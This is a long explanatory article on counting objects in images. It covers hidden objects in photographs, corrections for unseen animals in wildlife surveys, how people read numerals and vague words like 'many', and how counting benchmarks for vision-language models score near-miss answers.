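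Artificial boxes also make the task easier to score than real obstructions do, because someone had counted the objects before the box was added. *Learning To Count Everything* explains that FSC-147 already excluded most images in which heavy overlap prevented an accurate count. Because the boxes hid a similar share of objects in many pictures, a program could lower its average error by adding about 40% to every visible count, without learning anything about the particular scene.

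KINS is a better test in this respect because its 7,517 test photographs show real streets where vehicles and people block one another from view. The team asked 18,299 questions about them, one for each category present in each picture. The average error fell from 5.87 with CountGD to 4.03 with CountOCC for cars, and from 76.44 to 16.14 for pedestrians.

In the pedestrian results, CountGD must often have counted things that were not pedestrians. An undercount can't exceed the number of pedestrians present, and ordinary street photographs don't contain 76 on average. Much of CountOCC's advantage here therefore probably comes from making fewer false detections. KINS also records the visible part of each object alongside its full outline, which suggests that most of its objects are partly in view and belong in the visible count anyway.

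Filling in the hidden area with an AI image generator helped very little. When the team did this to the boxes on CARPK-OCC, CountGD's average error was 9.33, about the same as with the boxes left in place. When Pothiraj and colleagues tried the same approach on the CAPTURE photographs, GPT-4o's error rose slightly, from 14.8% to 15.9%. A generated image shows only what might be behind an obstacle, so it adds no evidence about what was there.

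Four examples in *Beyond Visible Evidence* show how hard it is to judge an inferred count. CountOCC got the hidden number right for evenly stacked toilet rolls and for an irregular arrangement of food. It inferred three hidden seagulls when there were four, and five hidden stamps when there were four. Exact match, which accepts only the reference count, would count the food answer as correct and the seagull answer as wrong, even though the visible part of the scene did not determine the hidden number in either case. The paper calls CountOCC's output a "conditional count", which depends on the visible surroundings and on regularities learned in training.

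### Evidence from outside the picture

Pothiraj and colleagues used patterns because they consider it unreasonable to expect a count of hidden objects without a pattern. If something covers part of a random pile of coins, there may be no coins underneath, or as many as in the rest of the pile. To justify a number, a viewer needs other evidence, such as a second photograph from another angle, a depth measurement or a label giving the total number of coins.

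Wildlife researchers often have to add animals that their photographs don't show. Hall, Mattern and colleagues (2026), in *First New Zealand fur seal population assessment at the Bounty Islands*, counted about 4,200 pups in drone images and added 2% for pups hidden under rocks. They took the figure from an earlier assessment, which estimated that less than 2% of the seals on these islands would be hidden from aerial photographs. The correction is small and sourced, but it treats an upper limit as the actual share. The team then multiplied the number of pups by 4.76 or 4.9, based on birth and survival rates, to estimate a total of 20,000 to 21,000 seals, most of which it had not counted.

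Surveys of dugongs, which are large marine mammals, can miss animals for two reasons, according to a 1989 paper by Marsh and the statistician Sinclair, included in Marsh's *Biological basis for managing dugongs and other large vertebrates* (1992). Perception bias arises when observers overlook visible animals. Availability bias arises when observers could not have seen the animals because murky water, vegetation or other animals hid them.

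To correct for perception bias, Marsh and Sinclair put two observers on each side of a small aircraft, both watching the same 200-metre strip of sea. A curtain separated the pair, and each spoke into a different track of a tape recorder, so neither knew what the other had reported. Suppose one observer sees *m* groups of dugongs, the other sees *r*, and *b* of those groups are the same. The estimated number of visible groups is:

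*N* = *m* × *r* / *b*

If one observer sees 40 groups, the other sees 36, and 30 groups are in both counts, then the second observer found 75% of the first observer's groups. The 36 groups are therefore probably about 75% of all visible groups, which gives a total of 48. Together the observers saw 46, so the correction multiplies their count by 1.04. In the actual surveys, this factor ranged from 1.02 to 1.20.

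The correction can be larger for a single observer. In one set of surveys analysed in *Errors in aerial survey count data*, one observer did not record about 36% of the sightings made by the other observer on the same side. *Practical Bias Correction in Aerial Surveys of Large Mammals* reports that uncorrected aerial counts may miss a third or more of wild hoofed animals, mainly because some are much harder to spot than others. This variation also makes the formula less reliable, because it assumes that all visible groups are equally easy to see. If both observers tend to overlook the same hard-to-spot animals, the estimate will be too low.

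The method works for still photographs too. Hodgson, Kelly and Peel (2023), in *Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers*, had three people search the same 3,490 images for dugongs. The researchers estimated from the overlap between sightings that the individual reviewers found 80%, 92% and 98% of the visible dugongs, and that together they found practically all of them. Pairs of observers in an aircraft found an estimated 95%. But these percentages cover only dugongs close enough to the surface to be seen. Similarly, comparing several raters' marks on a street photograph can show roughly how many visible people they missed, but not how many people were completely hidden behind parked cars.

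To correct for availability, Marsh and Sinclair first looked at clear, shallow water where every dugong was visible, and found that 80 of 480, or one in six, were at the surface. Suppose observers over murky water see 30 dugongs, ten of them at the surface. If one in six is at the surface there too, the area holds 60 dugongs, and the correction doubles the count. In Marsh and Sinclair's surveys, the correction multiplied the count by 1.06 to 3.08.

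The result depends heavily on the assumed share at the surface. An earlier shore-based study of dugongs in muddy water found only 1.9% at the surface. With that figure, the same ten animals would imply more than 500 dugongs. Nobody had tested the correction's reliability, so Marsh and Sinclair recommended it mainly for comparing repeated surveys of one area.

Pollock, Marsh and colleagues explain in *Estimating animal abundance in heterogeneous environments* that many surveys correct only for visible animals that observers missed, because estimating how many were hidden requires information from outside the survey. In *Compensating for geographic variation in detection probability with water depth*, Hagihara, Jones and colleagues (2018) attached depth recorders to 28 dugongs at three sites to measure how much time the animals spent near enough to the surface for an observer to see them. They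 then used these measurements to recalculate the results of old surveys.

In Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, the new estimates were 5.7 to 6.6 times the previous ones. In New Caledonia they were 3% to 30% lower, and in two of three surveys of Moreton Bay, near Brisbane, they hardly changed. Both calculations used the same sightings and differed only in their assumption about unseen animals. In Torres Strait, that assumption accounted for most of the final estimate.

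### A firm floor and an open ceiling

As with the street photograph, the visible count sets a minimum for the scene count, but there may be no maximum. In *The distribution and abundance of the dugong in Shark Bay, Western Australia*, Marsh, Prince and colleagues (1994) estimated a total of 10,146 dugongs after adjusting for both kinds of bias, and still called it a "minimum population estimate".

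The minimum depends on the visible count, which can be too high if somebody counts a mannequin or a shadow as a person, so it should include only objects that the viewer can identify with confidence. Hodgson and colleagues followed this rule when they left uncertain shapes out of their dugong counts. Under the same rule, the smudge at the far end of the street counts as two people in the minimum, even though there may be three.

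Sometimes the available space or a container limits how many objects could be hidden:

| Picture | Visible count | Possible scene count | What limits the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer crate of cans | 30 | 30 to 48 | The size of the crate |
| Cars on a road, with a lorry that could hide two more | 5 | 5 to 7 | The length of the hidden stretch |
| People in the street photograph | 13 or 14 | 13 or more | Nothing in the picture |

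The most plausible number can lie anywhere in these ranges. For a shop's unopened crate it is 48, the top of the range, because manufacturers normally fill crates. For the street it is close to the minimum, because few people crouch behind parked cars. The midpoint would be a poor answer in both cases.

A margin that extends equally far above and below the reference count works badly for hidden objects. For example, if a photograph shows 20 clearly visible birds around a rock that could hide up to eight more, a margin of 10% around 20 accepts answers from 18 to 22. This includes 18 and 19, which are too low whether or not hidden birds are counted, and excludes 23 to 28, any of which could be the true total. A margin of four around 24 accepts only 20 to 28, but it also gives full credit to a model that answers "26 birds". That answer is an over-specific claim, meaning one more precise than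 the image can support, even if six birds were behind the rock.

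## What do "five", "a dozen" and "several" commit a speaker to?

After deciding which objects to count, raters must decide which numbers a claim allows. "Exactly five people" allows one number, "about a dozen people" allows a few, and "several people" has no definite limits. Without "exactly", "five people" can mean different things, and linguists disagree about whether listeners take a round number such as 30 to be exact.

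### Is "five" true of seven people?

Suppose a photograph clearly shows seven people and a model says there are five. That answer is wrong if the question was how many people there are. But if someone had asked whether there were five people to carry a piano, "Yes, there are five people" would be true, because any group of seven includes a group of five. Lasersohn (1999) gives a similar example in *Pragmatic Halos*. "John has seven chairs" seems true even if he has more, but "John has exactly seven chairs" does not.

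A numeral therefore has an "exactly" reading and an "at least" reading. It can also mean "at most", as in "eight people" on a lift sign. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, describe three explanations for the "exactly" reading. Most linguists assume that "five" literally means at least five, and that listeners infer the upper limit because a speaker who knew of more people would normally have said so. Some others think that grammar supplies the limit, and some think that "five" literally means exactly five. All three explanations predict that listeners treat a numeral as exact unless the context suggests otherwise.

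A caption usually doesn't answer a particular question, so the rater has to guess what the number was for. If seven people are visible, "five people" is false as a headcount. It is true but incomplete if it describes the five people on a crossing while two others wait on the pavement. The "at least" reading can make a number that is too low acceptable, but not one that is too high, so "nine people" is false of seven whether it means exactly nine or at least nine.

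Most people apply the "exactly" reading when they have no context. Katzir and Ariel showed 420 speakers of American English a statement such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", told them the true number and asked whether the speaker was right. When the numbers matched, 97% of answers were yes. This fell to 15% when the true number differed by 3, 10% by 7 and 7% by 14. People accepted a statement more often if the true number was higher than the stated one, as the "at least" reading predicts, but they rejected most mismatches in both directions.

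### Why "thirty" may sound less exact than "thirty-one"

According to *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, a speaker who knows that 489 people attended a rally is not at fault for saying there were five hundred. Lasersohn explains this by treating the statement as literally false but close enough to the truth for the purpose.

In this theory, an expression has a literal value and a "pragmatic halo", a set of values that differ from the literal one only in ways that don't matter in the context. Suppose the halo of "three o'clock" contains 3:00, 3:01 and 3:02. If Mary arrived at 3:02, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false, but it is close enough to true because 3:02 is in the halo. "Exactly" shrinks the halo, and if that removes 3:02, "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock" isn't close enough.

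The purpose of a statement, rather than the size of the error, decides what belongs in the halo. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for the people of a town to fall asleep. They can say "the townspeople are asleep" if a few insomniacs are still awake, but not if a few guards are. Similarly, "30 people" may be a fair caption for a photograph of 31 people on a boat, but not an acceptable count for an inspector checking that the boat carries no more than 30.

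*On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* objects that Lasersohn does not explain how context determines the halo. *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019) argues that speaking loosely can make a claim harder to satisfy, whereas a halo should only make it easier because it always includes the literal value. For example, if "thirty" literally means at least thirty, it is literally true of 60 people, but a listener who takes it to mean roughly thirty would reject it. The paper proposes that listeners look for a loose reading that makes the claim relevant to the question under discussion.

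Halos also don't explain why people round to 30 and not to 31. Krifka (2007), in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, starts from a Swiss road sign that announces a stop sign in 103 metres, which looks absurdly precise where "100 metres" would look normal. Krifka proposes that people report numbers on scales of different coarseness. A fine scale has a point for every whole number, but a coarse one might have points only at 30, 40 and 50, with 40 standing for everything from about 35 to 45. People don't round to 31 because it appears only on the fine scale.

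A listener who hears "thirty-one" can infer that the speaker means exactly 31, because a speaker who wanted to be approximate would have said "thirty", which is shorter. "Thirty" could be exact or approximate. If an approximate "thirty" allows 10% either way, it covers the seven numbers from 27 to 33. When all numbers are equally likely beforehand, the true number is seven times as likely to be in that range as to be exactly 30, so the listener assumes that "thirty" is approximate. Context can override this assumption, as in an arithmetic lesson, where "thirty" means exactly 30.

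In his 2002 theory, Krifka assumed that people generally prefer approximate readings. He later rejected that assumption because, for example, someone who offers a car for a thousand euros would not accept slightly less on the grounds that "a thousand" is approximate. In his newer theory, he assumes only that speakers prefer simple expressions.

A longer number expression can be less exact than a shorter one. "Forty-five minutes" sounds more approximate than "forty minutes" because 45 minutes is three quarters of an hour and so lies on a coarser scale. "Twelve months" likewise sounds more approximate than "eleven months". By the same reasoning, "a dozen" could be approximate even though 12 is not a multiple of ten, because a dozen is a familiar unit.

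Krifka found some evidence that ease of expression influences which numbers people use. On Norwegian web pages in 2005, the word for 50 appeared 81,200 times, more often than the words for 40 (39,200) and 60 (19,400). The Danish words are based on multiples of twenty, which makes the word for 50 more complex than those for 40 and 60. In Danish, 50 was the least common of the three, with 15,500 uses against 26,800 for 40 and 36,400 for 60.

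### Speakers round, but do listeners notice?

Katzir and Ariel accept that speakers round. They cite studies in which people who were asked the time said 6:15 when it was 6:13, and jigsaw puzzle makers printed round numbers that were slightly off. But they object that listeners may still understand "thirty" as exactly 30.

In one experiment, 420 people judged whether a statement was a "reasonable description" of the facts. They accepted round numbers such as 30 more often than non-round ones such as 32 when the stated number was off by 3 or 7. But in the experiment described above, where another 420 people judged whether the speaker was right, the main analysis found no reliable difference between round and non-round numbers. A further analysis of the statements that were off by 3 found a small advantage for round numbers, but only when the true number was lower than the stated one.

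Katzir and Ariel also tested what people think a speaker means. Participants read a sentence such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and decided whether, according to the speaker, there were 27–33 marbles. A separate group judged a version with "close to 30". The table combines the results for round and non-round numbers, which were similar.

| Speaker's words | Accepted "27–33" | Accepted "close to 30" |
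|---|---|---|
| "exactly 30" | 6% | 21% |
| "30" | 10% | 37% |
| "about 30" | 86% | 87% |

People therefore treated a plain number much more like "exactly" than like "about". The low figure for "27–33" may be partly due to a practice round in which participants were told to reject a range after "exactly" and accept one after "about". The group that judged "close to 30" had no such practice, and most of them still rejected that phrase for a plain number.

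*Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013), however, reports user studies in which readers interpreted round numbers as approximations even without a word such as "about". Katzir and Ariel gave participants no reason for the number to matter, and used only counts below 100. They note that people may be more tolerant of measurements. In a study by Beltrama and Schwarz, 35% to 45% of participants accepted a round figure such as 200 when the true value was 207.06, depending on what kind of person the speaker seemed to be. *Rounding and magnitude*, a 2024 conference paper, argues that tolerance also grows with the size of the number, and that "200 people" would be acceptable for a meeting of 197 or 204.

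Raters may accept "30 birds" for a photograph of 33 birds if they are judging whether the description is reasonable, but reject it if they are judging whether the number is right. Two projects with equally careful raters could therefore get opposite results just because their rating forms use different questions.

### "About", "over", "up to" and ranges

Adding a word to a number can show how exact the number is and in which direction it might be wrong. *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* points out that such words can make a claim clearer, although people often think they make language vaguer. The table shows what some common wordings allow, and how each would fare if a photograph clearly showed 33 birds.

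| Claim | Numbers it allows | Verdict for 33 birds |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly 30 birds" | 30 | False |
| "30 birds" | 30, or anything from 30 up on the "at least" reading | False as an exact headcount |
| "about 30 birds" | 27 to 33, if "about" allows 10% | True |
| "over 30 birds" | 31 or more | True |
| "up to 30 birds" | 30 or fewer | False |
| "30 to 40 birds" | 30 to 40 | True |
| "dozens of birds" | 24 or more | True |

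"About" has no exact limits. Krifka suggests treating the allowed error as a share of the number, so that at 10% "ten" covers 9 to 11 and "one hundred" covers 90 to 110. People's estimates also spread out as numbers grow. "About a dozen" then covers 11 to 13 at 10%, and 10 to 14 at 20%. The visible count in the street photograph is 13 or 14, so at 10% whether "about a dozen people" is true depends on whether the smudge is two people or three. At 20% the claim is true either way.

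Model developers who automate grading have to choose how much error to accept. The rubric in *RuCL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about images, accepts estimates within roughly 10% to 20% for dense or partly hidden groups of more than ten. It also accepts ranges such as "50-60" and words such as "dozens", but requires an exact number for fewer than ten distinct objects. An answer of "about a dozen" for 14 people is off by about 14%, which is between the rubric's two percentages, so graders could reasonably disagree about whether to accept it.

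"Over" and "up to" each set only one limit. "Over 30 birds" is literally true of 300, though a reader would expect a number not far above 30, because a speaker who saw 300 would probably have chosen a closer figure. "Up to 30 birds" is literally true of four. Such wording is useful when a picture supports only one limit, as in "at least 13 people" for the street photograph.

A range shows how uncertain the speaker is, but it can be true simply because it is wide. "Between 5 and 500 birds" is true of the photograph with 33 but almost useless. "Dozens" has a similar weakness because it sets no firm upper limit, although a reader would probably expect "hundreds" for a flock of 300.

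### Words without a cut-off

"Many", "a few" and "several" are vague quantifiers. They have borderline cases, where a person can know the exact number and still not know whether the word applies. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, contrast these words with "all", which has no borderline cases. If one of 20 birds is black, "all the birds are white" is false, but no comparable fact determines whether 12 birds are "many".

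A standard analysis, which Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, set out, treats "many" as a comparison with a threshold:

"many *P* are *Q*" is true if |*P* ∩ *Q*| > *n*

Here |*P* ∩ *Q*| is the number of things that are both *P* and *Q*, such as birds that are white, and *n* is a threshold that depends on context, which can include what people expect and know about the situation. In this analysis, "some" has no such threshold because it is true if at least one thing is both *P* and *Q*. Listeners who hear "some" often also infer "but not all".

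The vagueness of "many" differs from the looseness of round numbers. "Thirty" has a definite literal value, so a speaker can correct it by saying "thirty-two, to be precise", but nobody can say precisely where "many" begins. Lasersohn therefore separates vagueness from looseness and applies halos only to looseness.

Researchers can avoid the difficulty by setting a cut-off. Wong and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Sorodoc and others that used "few" for less than 17% of the objects in a scene. Under that rule, "few" applies to 16 cats among 100 animals but not to 17. Wong and colleagues argue that a quantifier with a defined range is no longer vague, because the definition removes the borderline cases. If researchers define "many" as more than ten, their raters will give consistent verdicts, but the researchers will learn nothing about how readers understand the word. To model the vagueness,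 they need to record how acceptable people find the word at each number, so that the model can show acceptance rising gradually.

### The same number, a different word

Even a gradual scale would need adjusting for each scene, because the number of objects is only one influence on the word people choose. Wong and colleagues review several decades of experiments on the others:

- In 2005, Coventry, Newstead and Rajapakse found effects of how the objects were grouped and spaced, and of how many other objects were in the scene.
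- In 2000, Newstead and Coventry found effects of the objects' size and of their function in the scene.
- In 1987, Newstead, Pollard and Riezebos studied the size of the whole set, using questions such as how many marbles "several" would be out of 12.

Some of these effects may come from how many objects people think they see. Krueger's dots looked fewer when they were bunched together, so a viewer might be less likely to call a tight cluster "many". But expectations matter even when the number is known. Wong and colleagues suggest that 20 people at a conference would probably not seem like many, whereas 20 toddlers there might.

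Moxey and Sanford showed in 1993 that a speaker's choice of quantifier can reveal what the speaker had expected. They also studied how "few" and "a few" differ. "A few people were at the party" draws attention to those who came, while "few people were at the party" draws attention to those who stayed away. A photograph of five guests could support either sentence, but it can't show how many people the host had expected.

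Speakers also decide whether to mention a quantity at all. *How Do People Quantify Naturally* (2026) found that when Mandarin speakers described scenes, whether they gave a quantity and how precise it was depended on the number of objects, whether the objects were living things, and whether the description was spoken or written. A vague word in a caption therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the writer couldn't count the objects.

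### What 20,300 ratings show

VAQUUM measures how people apply vague quantifiers to real photographs. Wong and colleagues chose 1,089 images of 2 to 100 objects from two counting datasets. They divided that range into 33 groups of three numbers (2 to 4, 5 to 7 and so on) and drew 33 images for each group, so that small numbers would not dominate.

The 203 participants, all native English speakers, each rated 100 statements. A typical statement was "There are many apples in the image". Others used "few", "a few", "some" or "a lot of", and a control version was "There are apples in the image". Participants rated each statement on a slider from "Completely inaccurate" to "Completely accurate", and nobody saw the same image twice.

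As the count increased, ratings rose almost identically for "many" and "a lot of". They fell for "few" and "a few", and less steeply for "some". The team compared the effect of the count with the effects of how much of the image the objects filled and how large such objects typically are in real life. Each figure in the table shows how many standard deviations a rating changed when one of these three measures increased by one standard deviation, compared with the change for the control statement.

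| Word | Count | Area in the image | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "few" | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| "a few" | −0.38 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| "some" | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| "many" | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| "a lot of" | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The count had by far the largest effect, but the others were also statistically significant. At the same count, people were somewhat more willing to accept "many" for things that are large in real life, so they would be more likely to accept it for 20 elephants than for 20 grapes. The smaller effects are less certain because the team selected images to cover a wide range of counts, not of sizes, and used an automatic program to estimate the area.

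The full statistical model explained 50.3% of the variation in ratings. The quantifier, the count and the two size measures accounted for 45.9 percentage points of this, and differences between participants and kinds of object accounted for the other 4.4. The unexplained 49.7% must come from influences the model left out, such as spacing and expectations, and from inconsistency in the ratings. Knowing the quantifier and the exact count is therefore not enough to reliably predict how one person will rate a statement.

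VAQUUM is less informative about individual pictures. Its 20,300 ratings cover six statements for each of 1,089 images, or about three ratings for each statement about an image. That is enough to show general trends, but not to estimate what share of people would accept "many" for a particular photograph. The dataset also leaves out "several".

### Models that write one thing and judge another

Wong and colleagues tested five vision-language models on the same statements and obtained judgments in three ways. First, they asked "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?", replacing "apples" with the relevant objects, and calculated how likely the model was to give each statement as its answer. Second, they asked the model to score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100. Third, they listed all six statements and calculated how likely the model was to choose each one.

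The table shows how closely the results for two of the models matched the human ratings. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation means the model tended to score the word higher where people rated it lower.

| Model and method | "few" | "a few" | "some" | "many" | "a lot of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, probability as an answer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
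| LLaVA-OneVision, choice from a list | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Molmo, probability as an answer | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Molmo, choice from a list | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Molmo's results for "many" and "a lot of" went from a weak mismatch with people's answers to a moderate match when the team showed it all the options. LLaVA-OneVision was more consistent, but how well it matched people depended on the question. When the team asked "How would you describe the image?" without mentioning an amount, the model tended to choose "a lot of" whatever the count.

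When asked for scores, two of the models mostly failed to give a number. The other three usually gave scores near 0 or 100, although people had used the whole slider for vague words. The two LLaVA models gave high scores to "some" at almost any count, perhaps because they treated it as meaning only that the objects were present. The scores bore no relation to how likely the models were to produce the same statements, so a developer who asks a model to grade its own captions can't assume that the grades reflect its word choice.

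All five models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated VAQUUM on the leading models of 2026. The closest newer test is by Montero and colleagues, who compared 240 people with five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, in six languages. Each image contained 100 shapes, a mix of black squares and white circles. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to complete a sentence about the squares, and also estimated what percentage of the shapes were squares. The estimates helped to separate errors in judging the amount from differences in how the words were used.

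The two models trained to reason step by step, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, estimated the percentages better than the other three, but they still used the words differently from people. People most often chose "most" when they judged that 91% to 100% of the shapes were squares. For the two reasoning models, the most common range was between 51% and 70%. GPT-4o even used "most" for proportions below half, which contradicts the word's definition. Better counting alone may therefore not make a model use quantity words as people do. The test used proportions of drawn shapes, so it can't show whether today's models would call 13 people in a photograph "many".

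### Clearly right, clearly wrong or borderline

Raters can still check vague words. "Many birds" is clearly right for a photograph of 90 gulls on a small rock, and "many people" is clearly wrong for a portrait of two. "Many people" is borderline for the 13 or 14 people in the street photograph, because it might seem right on a village lane and wrong on a main shopping street. If half the raters accept it, that proportion is a reasonable measure of how well the word fits, and forcing a majority verdict would discard it.

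A rater may be unsure how many people are in a photograph, or unsure whether a word like "many" fits that number. Even a sharper photograph would not settle whether 14 people are "many". A rater who can only mark "unsure" cannot record which difficulty they had.

A true claim can also give the reader too little information. "Some people" is true of the street photograph, a family portrait and a full stadium. "At least 13 people" rules out the portrait, and "13 or 14 people" also rules out the stadium. If raters record only whether a claim is true, all three descriptions of the street get the same mark, and training on those marks encourages a model to use the safest one, "some people".

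## How do counting benchmarks score an answer that is nearly right?

Most counting benchmarks avoid vague words by asking for a single number. A program compares that number with the reference count, so the designers have to decide how large a difference to accept. If a photograph shows 300 birds, "299" and "30" are both wrong, but 299 would be good enough for almost any purpose.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

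The absolute error is *e* = |*ŷ* − *y*|, where *y* is the reference count and *ŷ* is the model's answer. The table shows how five rules score four answers that are slightly too high. "6 for 5" means an answer of 6 when the reference count is 5.

| Rule | Accepts an answer if | 6 for 5 | 13 for 12 | 43 for 40 | 330 for 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | *e* = 0 | No | No | No | No |
| Within one | *e* ≤ 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
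| 5% margin | *e* ≤ 0.05 × *y* | No | No | No | No |
| 10% margin | *e* ≤ 0.1 × *y* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10% margin with a floor of one | *e* ≤ max(1, 0.1 × *y*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model's accuracy is the share of questions on which the rule accepts its answer.

The first case could arise in the street photograph if an annotator counted only the five adults on the crossing and a model also counted the toddler. A 10% margin rejects the model's answer but accepts 30 extra birds in a flock of 300. Because answers are whole numbers and 10% of any count below ten is less than one, the margin accepts only exact answers for those counts. A 5% margin does the same for counts below 20. If most of a benchmark's counts are below ten, its accuracy "within 10%" therefore requires exact answers to most of its questions.

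A floor of one object solves that problem but is lenient for the smallest counts. If the picture shows one person, the rule accepts both "none" and "two". The floor makes no difference from ten upwards, where a 10% margin already allows an error of one. The within-one rule is instead too strict for large counts, such as a flock of 300, where it is nearly as strict as exact match.

Designers also need to specify whether an error equal to the limit passes. The answer of 330 is off by exactly 10%, so it passes if the rule allows errors of "at most 10%" and fails if the rule requires "less than 10%".

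### Measuring the size of the error

A benchmark can instead report how far the answers are from the reference counts. For *N* questions, the two usual measures are:

mean absolute error = (1/*N*) × Σ |*ŷ* − *y*|

root mean squared error = √[(1/*N*) × Σ (*ŷ* − *y*)²]

The errors in the four cases are 1, 1, 3 and 30, so the mean absolute error is 8.75 and the root mean squared error is 15.1. The flock of birds contributes 86% of the total absolute error and 99% of the total squared error. Both measures therefore mostly reflect performance on the most crowded images, and squaring makes the effect stronger.

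Relative error divides each error by its reference count. In the same four cases it is 20%, 8.3%, 7.5% and 10%, so the extra person on the crossing becomes the worst mistake. *CAPTURE* uses a variant of this measure.

Another option is to calculate accuracy at several margins and average the results:

average accuracy = (1/*K*) × [*A*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *A*(*r*<sub>*K*</sub>)]

Here *A*(*r*) is the accuracy with margin *r*, and *K* is the number of margins. With margins of 0%, 10% and 20%, an exact answer earns full credit, an answer within 10% earns two-thirds and an answer within 20% earns one-third. The answer of 6 for 5 would earn one-third, and the other three answers two-thirds each. This gives partial credit for near misses without letting one very large error dominate the score. But the choice of margins determines how much credit each near miss gets, and an error of one still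 earns less on a small count than on a large one.

### UNICBench

*UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,508 questions about 5,300 images. Most of the images come from existing collections, including FSC-147, the CARPK dataset of car parks and several crowd datasets. The average number of objects per image ranges from fewer than six in pictures of aeroplanes to more than 350 in pictures of crowds.

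The team reports "hit rates" at 100%, 90% and 80%, which correspond to an exact match, a 10% margin and a 20% margin. Its formula divides the error by max(1, *y*), where *y* is the true count. The 1 prevents division by zero but doesn't guarantee a margin of at least one object, so an answer of 6 when the true count is 5 has an error of 20% and fails at the 10% margin.

| Model | Exact match | Within 10% | Within 20% | Mean absolute error |
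|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-241B | 21.9% | 40.5% | 57.1% | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.3% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 90.0 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 44.6% | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.2% | 32.8% | 50.5% | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.6% | 28.6% | 43.2% | 41.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 9.3% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 16,686.6 |

Only three of the 21 models came within 20% of the reference count on more than half the questions. People whose estimates have a spread of 23%, like those in Revkin and colleagues' experiment, would come within 20% of a large number about 60% of the time if their estimates centred on it. The best model was therefore no more accurate than a person making unbiased estimates at a glance, even though the benchmark also includes images with only a few objects. All 21 models are now old.

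The mean absolute errors give a very different ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest exact-match score but came fifteenth by mean absolute error, behind the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. InternVL3.5-1B came within 20% on a quarter of the questions, yet its mean absolute error was 16,686.6. A single answer that was about 90 million too high would account for nearly all of that error, and would also explain the model's mean squared error of 1.5 trillion. The same answer would lower a hit rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

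Reporting the error separately for images with few and many objects helps show where it comes from. GPT-5 mini's answers were off by an average of 2.1 on images with up to 10 objects, 10.0 on those with 11 to 100, and 155.0 on those with more than 100. An error of 2.1 is large for a picture of five people, but it has almost no effect on an overall average that includes crowds.

### How many wrong answers are near misses?

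*CountQA* (Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller counts, with a median of nine across 1,528 questions about 1,001 photographs of everyday scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models tested, giving the exact count for 42.9% of questions. Accepting answers within 5% of the true count raised its accuracy to 46.0%, and accepting answers within 10% raised it to 58.3%.

At least half of these questions have a reference count of nine or less, so a 10% margin doesn't change their scores. The gain of 15.4 percentage points must have come from the rest, where the margin raised Gemini's accuracy by at least 30.8 points. Near misses were therefore common when there were ten or more objects. The 5% margin added only 3.1 points because it makes no difference for counts below 20.

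Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues found far fewer near misses in *VisualOverload* (2025). They asked 37 models 559 counting questions about 150 paintings full of small figures and details. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched the reference count on 41.7% of the questions. Allowing a 10% margin of error raised the models' average accuracy by only 1.6%, and they concluded that the errors were typically severe.

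To compare the three benchmarks fairly, the next table averages the published scores of all the models in each study rather than using only the best models, because *VisualOverload* gives only an average for its margin. The table treats the 1.6% as percentage points.

| Benchmark | Models | Average exact match | Gain from a 10% margin | Share of wrong answers within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICBench | 21 | 16.4% | 12.6 points | 15% |
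| CountQA | 15 | 22.9% | 9.8 points | 13% |
| VisualOverload | 37 | 26.0% | 1.6 points | 2% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the counts. Gavrikov and colleagues note that small reference counts are more frequent in their benchmark. If a painting shows four ships and a model answers "five", a 10% margin rejects the answer, just as it rejects "forty". So the small gain isn't evidence that most errors were severe. Accuracy improved more with margins of 50% and 100%, which could partly reflect answers that were off by only one or two. For example, a 50% margin accepts "three" when the reference count is two.

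Some models answered that there were too many objects to count. *VisualOverload* treats this refusal as an answer of zero, which has a relative error of 100% and so never counts as nearly right.

The choice of models also affects how much a margin raises scores. In CountQA, a 10% margin added 10 to 15 points for each of the nine strongest models but only about 5 points for the three older LLaVA models. *VisualOverload* tested many small models, which would lower its average gain. Its images are also paintings, and a model may misread the style and miss whole groups of figures. A within-one score for each benchmark would help separate these explanations by showing how many rejected answers on small counts were off by one object.

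### Refusals and answers with two numbers

Rong and colleagues told every model to reply with a number and "Never refuse to answer". Most of the models then gave a usable number every time. This makes their scores easier to compare, but it also prevents the benchmark from distinguishing a model that can work out the count from one that guesses because the prompt requires a number.

If a model still gives no usable number, UNICBench leaves that question out of its accuracy and error figures and reports the share of usable answers separately. This can reward a model for failing to answer difficult questions. In the benchmark's audio section, where models count sounds, GPT-Audio-mini had an average error of 0.6 but gave a number for 63% of the questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered all of them and had an average error of 29.2, mostly because of a few recordings with very high counts. The two averages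 cover different questions, so they don't show which model counts better.

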